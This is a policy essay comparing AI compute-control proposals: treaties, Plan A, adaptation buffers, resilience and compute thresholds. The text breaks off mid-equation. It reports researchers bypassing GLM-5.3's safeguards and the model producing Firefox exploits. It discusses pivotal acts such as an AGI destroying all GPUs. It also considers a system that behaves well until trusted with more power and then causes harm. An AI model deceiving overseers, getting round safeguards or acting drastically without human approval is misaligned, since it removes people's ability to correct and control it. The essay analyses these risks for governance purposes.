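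Barnett recommends that governments act early, through steps that would not themselves halt AI development. They could track chips, limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power instead. They could also keep chip manufacturing concentrated, pay for better monitoring technology, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. This advice is sensible if the steps are as cheap as Barnett thinks. But a government that followed it still wouldn't know whether it had one year left or ten, so it would find it hard to know when the effort had become pointless.

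### Plan A and other proposals

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, describes a treaty under which AI would continue to advance, but more slowly. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that also wrote the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, calls the new one a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's view that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

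The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, reports the scenario's estimate that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect. The two governments cap the capabilities of the AI systems there and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people and use these systems to work on alignment.

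Alexander gives three reasons why the plan doesn't aim for a longer delay. Arms agreements tend to break down; New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed after a little more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't doing so. Plan A is therefore meant to finish before costs fall that far, while the MIRI agreement tries to stop them from falling.

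The estimate of more than a decade for a secret project is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". Consumer hardware could also become a problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under Plan A, governments might have to limit sales of this hardware or redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them if production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level.

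The idea of a worldwide limit on training predates both plans. Andrea Miotti co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023, and Scher and colleagues list Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) among the plans to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready. The plan most similar to the MIRI agreement is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has the same training limits but a different governing body, a 15-member council with five permanent and ten elected seats. The council would take most decisions by majority vote, so neither the United States nor China would have a veto.

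| Proposal | Limit on compute | Who is bound | Research | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (2025) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed from 10^22; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in monitored sites | The US and China first, then as many states as possible; force as a last resort against others | Bans or supervises work that makes training cheaper or easier to hide | No end date |
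| Treaty draft for Yudkowsky and Soares's book (2025) | The same; the book itself names 8 chips as a clearly safe limit | All member states, under a new international agency; no AI chips for non-members | Restricted, within limits that the agency can adjust | No date given; meant for "present conditions" |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | No fixed number; a ceiling on ability that rises over time | The US and China; others join in return for shared benefits | Published, but some methods may not be used | Until about 2040 |

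The proposals differ most sharply over research. Under Plan A, as described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would publish the architectures and training methods used in the most advanced data centres. This is meant to help outsiders notice dangerous practices and to speed up safety research. Companies would also have less reason to look for better algorithms if they had to give them away.

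In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic warned that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The critic wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances, with the United States and China each placing officials in the other's laboratories. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to such restrictions if governments had the will and could reduce that harm.

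Another participant pointed out that the critic's scheme would give both governments any very efficient algorithm that was found, which each could then use in secret. Restricting publication would still keep it from terrorists and small companies, but it wouldn't give the two main parties much reason to trust each other. The critic accepted that such a discovery would probably be disastrous either way, and mainly hoped to delay it.

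### What happens if the agreement breaks down

Plan A slows software progress while companies continue to build data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this could make a failure of the agreement much worse. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research produce better systems, which then do the research faster. More chips could speed up this process.

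In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start one, and the banned methods would be available in published papers.

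In response to this problem, Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. American chips would work only as long as China kept sending them encrypted permission, and vice versa. If one side cheated, the other would cut off its chips and destroy its data centres.

Forethought doubts that either side could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. The fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks would also discourage punishment, because China would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's in response to cheating. China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the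 punishment without human approval, though that would require great confidence in them.

How much the build-up of compute matters depends on what would happen without the agreement. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and will almost certainly kill everyone, speeding it up changes little. If the risk is closer to 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the build-up could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

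This objection applies less to the MIRI agreement, because it would ban research into better AI chips and let the council cap production. But it would leave existing chips in place, and a state that broke the agreement could use them quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, which might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and instead rely on inspections and the threat of force.

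Forethought would prefer to ban new data centres and chip factories at first and let AI advance slowly through better software. If that proved unsafe, governments could allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres. The disadvantage is that better software lowers the compute that a secret project needs, and software leaks more easily than chips. Forethought would reduce the leakage by tightening security and favouring methods that work well only on very large clusters or specialised chips.

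## The case that controls buy time for defences

Plan A would use its delay for alignment research. Other researchers want time to prepare for criminals and terrorists getting the kind of AI that only a few companies have today. They think controls on chips can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it, so the value of the controls depends on how well governments and companies prepare in the meantime.

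### How an ability spreads as costs fall

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) set out the economics in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, and their longer 2023 version gives the equations. A developer invests i dollars in training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and current methods determine how well the resulting model performs, p = f_a(b). Performance is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware and methods both improve, so the same investment yields higher performance each year.

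As training costs fall, more people can afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer, including the richest, also gets a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on training each year and another spends $10 million. Training a model with some ability X costs $1 billion at the start, and that cost falls fourfold a year. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected roughly this rate, a thousandfold fall over five years. The last two columns of the table show what each developer's best model would have cost to train at the start.

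| Year | Cost of ability X | Best model on $1 billion, at starting prices | Best model on $10 million, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 | $250 million | $4 billion | $40 million |
| 2 | $63 million | $16 billion | $160 million |
| 3 | $16 million | $64 billion | $640 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $256 billion | $2.6 billion |

The small developer reaches X after about three years and four months. By then the large developer can train a model that would originally have cost $100 billion, so it is just as far ahead as it was at the start.

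The delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio between the budgets divided by the logarithm of the yearly fall in cost. Here that is log 100 / log 4, or about 3.3 years. If costs fell tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the delay would be two years. A chip control that made compute ten times more expensive for the small developer would add about 20 months at the fourfold rate and a year at the tenfold rate. Stricter enforcement would add more time only if it raised the penalty above tenfold.

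Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods and prices, and that developers use only models they train themselves. In practice, the largest spenders have raised their budgets faster than others and keep some methods secret, which lengthens the delay. If the large developer in the example doubled its budget every year, the small one would need almost five years to match an ability the large one first reached in year three.

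The last assumption is wrong in the other direction, because a small group may only have to wait for someone richer to publish a dangerous model's weights.

### What the leaders can do first

The companies that spend the most on training usually encounter a dangerous ability first, so they can test for it, warn the government and hold the model back while others prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require these companies to share what they find. Officials could then restrict laboratory equipment and have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with instructions for making a pathogen would still struggle to make it. The companies could also use their models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and with more chips they could run more copies than an attacker.

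Whether controls buy time for defences depends on the leading developers noticing the danger. Some abilities become apparent only after many people are using a model. Others may not need much compute. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if there is a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s, and developers who were still behind could catch up.

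Pilz and colleagues don't think defence will always be possible. If an ability strongly favours attackers, or if nobody can control models above a certain level, they think governments may have to restrict development, for example through a moratorium on particular research.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) in reply to *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees with them that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks easier and that some people would attempt them. But she thinks a serious attempt to keep such AI from terrorists indefinitely would fail and restrict everyone else's freedom.

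Toner's argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. The most advanced models at any given time need ever larger clusters, while a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, gets cheaper to develop every year. She compares controlling a fixed capability to living in a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. She thinks export controls can limit how many developers build world-class clusters but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

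Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year, so someone with only that hardware may not have to wait long.

Toner calls the time between the first appearance of an ability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure improve their security and plan for recovery from large cyberattacks. Against pandemics, they could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner, who is not a specialist in either field, offers these as examples of the scale of work required. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024)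 had also urged such preparation, because limiting who has AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply.

Companies can lengthen a buffer by keeping their newest models private, which delays its end. Toner favours some nonproliferation of this limited kind. Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier, because people can prepare as soon as they are confident that an ability is coming. Toner thought the buffer had already begun in early 2025 for AI that helps novices create known pathogens.

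She is not confident that the strategy will work, because several threats could arrive at once or a new technique could suddenly make public models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, since people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI could therefore accept her argument about terrorists and still want a treaty.

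She may disagree with supporters of nonproliferation less than it seems. She reports that many of them, when questioned, turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, do seem to want stronger restrictions.

### When a weaker AI is enough

Having a better AI doesn't necessarily let defenders protect people, since an attacker releasing a pathogen only has to infect people before a treatment is available. Pilz and colleagues concede that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Toner thinks advanced models can defend against older ones in some cases, but wouldn't rely on this alone.

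Cybersecurity has provided the first real test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software attacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026).

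The head start lasted less than five months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. After the weights were released, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also published an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities.

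Finding flaws first is useful only if the repairs reach people in time. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before users receive the update, and a published repair can show an attacker where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. The model produced working attacks against all six versions tested, for about $1,000 in compute each, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it.

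A defender with a better model can still lose to an attacker with a worse one if the defender's customers are slow to update. But similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent around $100,000 on compute. The researchers recommend releasing updates faster and keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, neither of which requires a better AI than the attacker's.

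Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in the article, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites the analyst Nathan Lambert, who observed that more than a month after the release of the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is mildly reassuring, although a month is a short time and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

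A few months may be enough for a software company to repair its most important code, but not for every hospital to replace its old computers, let alone for a country to build vaccine factories. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that the US government would use the time well. Preparation takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies.

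### The CNAS forecast and what happened

In March 2024, CNAS estimated how long US export controls on advanced chips would delay developers in China, assuming that the technical threshold stayed fixed and the controls were as effective as possible. Those developers would have to keep using older chips, and by 2027 they would pay about ten times as much for the same training as developers with newer chips. But CNAS also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every eight to nine months. At that rate, overcoming a tenfold disadvantage takes 27 to 30 months, which fits CNAS's conclusion that developers without newer chips would be two to three years behind.

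The actual lag has been much shorter. Between January and May 2026, the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies make the leading open models, including GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the best of them at hacking when it came out in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had put GLM-5.3 within about the same range. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company,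 had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

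All of these figures are well below two years. CNAS's forecast is far too high as an estimate of what the real controls would achieve by the end of 2026, though it may still be right about controls that nobody evades, and its tenfold penalty was for 2027. The controls probably account for only part of the lag, since Chinese developers might have trailed even with free access to chips.

Followers also seem to need less compute than the simple model implies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. At CNAS's rate of algorithmic progress, that difference alone should put the two Chinese companies more than two years behind. These totals are a rough guide because they include the cost of serving customers. Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers (distillation),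 which chip controls don't directly prevent.

### Why cheaper training can raise spending on compute

The leaders' head start also depends on whether they keep spending more. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, yet V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B. An Epoch AI essay argued that this would lead companies to buy more chips, not fewer as many commentators predicted in early 2025.

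Some people had made the same prediction by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. The essay calls this a weak argument, since more efficient cars have tended to save fuel. Whether spending on AI rises depends on how readily AI replaces other things people pay for, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If AI work became half as expensive and businesses bought three times as much of it in place of human labour, their spending on AI would rise by half, but if they bought only a little more, it would fall.

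Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold over the deep-learning era, even as the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Efficiency and spending can therefore rise together, though these trends don't show that one caused the other. Efficiency gains might increase spending through the performance effect, because if a better method also works on the largest training runs, those runs become more worthwhile.

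The history of ordinary computers suggests that this may not last. Spending on computing infrastructure grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, even as computation became far cheaper, and then declined as a share of the economy. AI could follow the same path once most people have a model good enough for their routine tasks. The essay predicts that spending on AI will grow further because AI could replace workers. Labour income makes up about 60% of US GDP, while spending on all computing hardware makes up 0.6%, so spending could in principle rise a hundredfold.

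If spending keeps rising, the leaders can stay well ahead and defenders will have more computing power. But governments will also have many more chips to track. If demand levels off instead, the leaders will have less reason to increase their budgets, and others will catch up sooner.

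## The case that controls cannot last

Toner expects controls on any given AI capability to fail eventually and wants defenders to use the time before then. Two other groups also expect controls to fail but draw opposite conclusions. One fears that a careless developer will build an AGI that kills everyone, and concludes that somebody must build an aligned AGI first and use it to stop the rest. The other thinks nonproliferation is itself dangerous and would rather help societies withstand harm.

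### Why restraint might only delay AGI

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, developers will be able to build AGI with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. He guessed that two years after the first developer could destroy the world, five more could do so.

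If all the leading companies held back together, they would delay this moment without removing the danger. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a near-total worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

It also wouldn't help for a careful company to build only a weak, harmless AI. He remarked that a sponge is harmless too, but it doesn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. On this view, whoever builds AGI first must use it to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one. This is usually called a pivotal act. The original definition, quoted in the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, is broader and covers any action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later".

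Yudkowsky's example was to "burn all GPUs", using microscopic machines designed by the AGI. He didn't recommend this. He chose it to show roughly how much power the task would take, and thought every real option was too extreme for people to discuss seriously.

Yudkowsky also argued that no modest act would be enough, because if one were, people could do it today without AGI. An AI that can do what people cannot is also able to kill them if its goals are wrong, so its developers have to align it correctly on the first attempt. They can learn from weaker systems, but some problems may appear only in stronger ones. He thought researchers could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but were not on course to solve it with one attempt and a deadline.

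The argument depends most on Yudkowsky's premise that nothing weaker than a dangerous AI could stop later projects. The premise that chips and methods will spread is easier to accept, since the best open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only months. But a worldwide halt with inspections is out of reach today at least partly because governments don't want one, and a serious accident could change their minds. Fairly weak AI systems might also make inspections cheaper. An enforced halt that held for many years against determined cheats would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's premise, as would good evidence that AGI will always take more compute than a small group can hide.

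### Who would stop the other projects

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed that humanity may need a drastic change of course but objected to one laboratory bringing it about. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch argued that a laboratory planning to destroy everyone's chips would frighten its competitors into trying to act first. The laboratory would also need staff willing to violate property rights and national borders, whom its managers might reasonably fear.

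Critch preferred a process in which many states and companies each did part of the work. For example, they could make the internet much more secure and build a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running rogue AI. Some might design the devices while others install them on their own territory.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer and what they would do to countries that refused. Other readers worried that any software able to recognise a rogue AI would be complex enough for the AI to hack, and that a false alarm could lead to an attack on a computer in China or Russia.

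Both versions are still compute controls. An aligned AGI that destroyed GPUs would be enforcing a very strict control, and Critch's network would need much of the same monitoring as a treaty. In 2022, Yudkowsky doubted that governments could maintain such control for long without a powerful AI.

### Why Yudkowsky now argues for a ban

By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for the kind of halt he had treated as an exception. In a *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he urged governments to shut down all large clusters and training runs, track every GPU sold and limit the compute anyone could use for training. The limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient and would apply to governments and militaries too.

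This is largely consistent with the earlier position. If nobody can align an AGI before the deadline, nobody can safely use one to stop the others, and the remaining option is to postpone the deadline. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. Any government whose leaders believe this has a reason to stop.

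*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, treats whether leaders will understand the danger as the main uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares think a halt would be realistic if leaders did understand it. They think some countries might still go ahead, so they want monitoring and strict enforcement, and they see some precedent for these in the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

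A falling compute limit would eventually reach the level of ordinary computers, which is why the MIRI agreement also restricts research. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument still applies to any ban that does not restrict research.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, start from a very different view of the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people remaining in control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question.

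Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on publishing model weights. They think such policies are unenforceable because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and falling costs allow more developers to train powerful models. Criminals can ignore licensing rules, and inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training takes fewer chips. Governments would have to adopt increasingly harsh measures to keep control.

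They add that even the high cost of training a leading model is insignificant to a state or a rich company. This argument is less convincing against chip controls, which are meant to make chips hard to get at any price.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think nonproliferation makes society brittle. If many products depend on the same model, one flaw in it exposes all of them, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study the most advanced models. And a government that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that a single breakthrough that lowers training costs could have the same effect as a leak.

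They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Some of their recommended measures protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. Others build technical expertise in government, fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers or help defenders adopt AI. They consider all of these useful whatever happens with AI. They also recommend promoting competition, partly through open models, but concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously here and be ready to change course, which is difficult with open models because nobody can recall published weights.

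The argument about misuse depends on whether defences can keep up once an ability is common. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls on materials and equipment to guard against bioterrorism, much as Pilz and colleagues do. In cybersecurity, free programs have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw, and defenders have used them to improve their products. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes were painful, and that 15-year-olds could for a time bring down major shopping sites.

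The recent experiments with GLM-5.3 support both sides, since the model produced working attacks on Firefox but failed against Chrome. The argument would not hold for pathogens if a cheap one could spread faster than any affordable defence could respond, even if software companies were defending well against cyberattacks.

On misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor separately assume that organisations will try an AI in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, and that a badly behaved system will fail those earlier tests. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it. A system that behaved well in every minor job and then caused serious harm once it had more power would be evidence against them. Yudkowsky predicts roughly this, and if he is right, the evidence could come too late to help.

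### The worry about concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that defending against a superintelligence conflicts with defending against people who misuse AI. Controlling a superintelligence would mean concentrating authority over AI. They worry more about people using AI to commit terrorism, undermine democracy or, most commonly, enrich themselves in ways that increase inequality. Protecting against such misuse often means making powerful AI more widely available. An aligned AGI that could destroy every GPU would be an extreme case of the concentrated authority they fear, because whoever controlled it could also stop harmless projects.

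They think distrust of users could even help create a dangerous AI. A company that wants its model to judge whether a request is malicious may give the model more personal data, independence and authority. If this were done widely, it would produce systems with the kind of power people fear in a superintelligence.

They also object on political grounds. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't justify restricting people's freedom with a belief that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to settle the disagreement. Their 2026 essay adds that each new technology prompts demands for similar powers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly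 aided a crime.

How much power a chip control concentrates depends on how many chip owners it covers, and as training gets cheaper, it has to cover smaller ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of controls to specify where they would stop, but do not reject every control themselves. They call chip export controls a "modest intervention" and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

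### Whether compute thresholds track risk

A threshold can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker criticised governments for giving no scientific reason to choose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work.

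Much of her evidence comes from small models. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. However, parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute, because a developer can use a great deal of compute on a small model by training it on more data.

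Her point about improvements made after training is stronger. Developers can improve a model by letting it reason for longer, use tools or look up information. By one estimate, these changes can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, yet they add little or nothing to the official total. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a gain of that size equals one and a half to almost three years of progress.

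Developers can also exploit unclear rules about what to count. A product may combine several models that are each below the threshold. Under the revoked Executive Order 14110, a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biology by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Developers can instead fine-tune an existing model, which Ansari notes typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

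*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure. Tests of a model's abilities give more information about risk, but they come later and are easier to rig. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine, then base the required safeguards on the results. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the most advanced models, which have consistently used the most compute.

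Regulators can also revise a threshold, and Heim and Koessler suggest considering this at least every few months. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, but also a reason to raise it, because they let more small companies and universities train models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 of them 10^26.

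Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself, much as the European Union defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. Regulators would rank models on several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5% to 10%. This threshold would rise as the leading models improve, whereas the one Yudkowsky proposed would fall. Hooker's approach would keep regulators' workload manageable, but dangerous models could escape review if enough others ranked above them. Of the 165 models projected for 2028, a 10% rule would cover 16 or 17 and leave out nearly 150, even if all 165 could help make a pathogen.

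Hooker's argument depends on compute being a poor guide to danger, so it would be much weaker if dangerous abilities appeared at predictable amounts of compute, as some coding abilities seem to. The reply to Hooker depends on dangers appearing first in the largest models. A small specialised model that could design a pathogen would be a serious counterexample.

The reply also defends reporting rules better than it defends a ban. Under reporting rules, a regulator who examines a harmless model has wasted some time, and can still use other criteria to find a dangerous model below the threshold. A ban based on compute alone would leave any dangerous run below the limit legal. Heim and Koessler generally oppose using compute alone to decide what safeguards to require, except when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies.

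### Failing eventually and failing too soon

A compute control that eventually fails may still be useful if it lasts until the work it is meant to protect is done, so showing that controls can't last forever doesn't show that they will fail too soon. Four years would give software companies ample time to repair their most important code, but it would be far too short if alignment research takes decades, as the MIRI staff think it could.

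Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to estimating F when they argue that investing in resilience is urgent if nonproliferation can delay the spread of models by only a few months. But that figure comes from the gap between the most advanced models and those already available to the public. Companies are free to publish weights today, so the gap is weak evidence of how long a strict control would last. They could answer that a strict control would restrict freedom too much, which may be true but is a different objection from saying that it would not last.

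Kapoor and Narayanan's point about brittleness is a better reason to expect controls to fail before the work is done. If controls make governments complacent, preparation slows and W grows. But Kapoor and Narayanan mainly blame slow preparation on the US government's weakness at ordinary policymaking. Chip controls didn't cause that weakness, and dropping them wouldn't fix it. It would help to know whether governments that restricted access to AI later spent less on defences than those that didn't.

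For Yudkowsky, W is the time researchers need to align a powerful AGI. Delay gives them more time but not a second attempt. If alignment takes 30 years and restraint lasts 10, the world will still face the danger without a solution. But F can change too, because governments can lower a compute limit or restrict the research that undermines it.

The eventual failure of a control is a decisive objection only if the control is meant to last indefinitely, as a permanent ban on AGI would be. The MIRI agreement only has to last until alignment research is finished, but nobody knows how long that will take.

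## How fast training needs are falling, and for whom

Supporters and critics of compute controls agree that reaching a given level of ability takes less training compute each year, but they disagree about how much less. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold fall each year, from a study of models built up to 2023, to a 60-fold fall, from a study of more recent models. Any average can also hide large differences between developers, because some improvements mainly help those who already have many chips.

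### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If an old method needs C_old FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C_new, then

CEG = C_old / C_new.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculate the compute gain from the transformer design, where a gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. In 2017, a small transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP matched the best earlier system for translating English into French, which had used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of about 23. A larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to match a system that had used 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of about 52.

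The gain from a new training method may depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to do as well as the old method with C FLOP. If f rises with C, a large company saves a greater proportion of its compute than a student does from the same idea. Most estimates of yearly progress assume that f is constant, which would mean both save the same proportion.

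### The main estimates

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out later stages that teach it to reason or follow instructions.

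Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of ability. They put 179 models and 38 standard tests on a single scale, then assumed that a model's ability depends on its training compute F as follows:

ability = k log F + b

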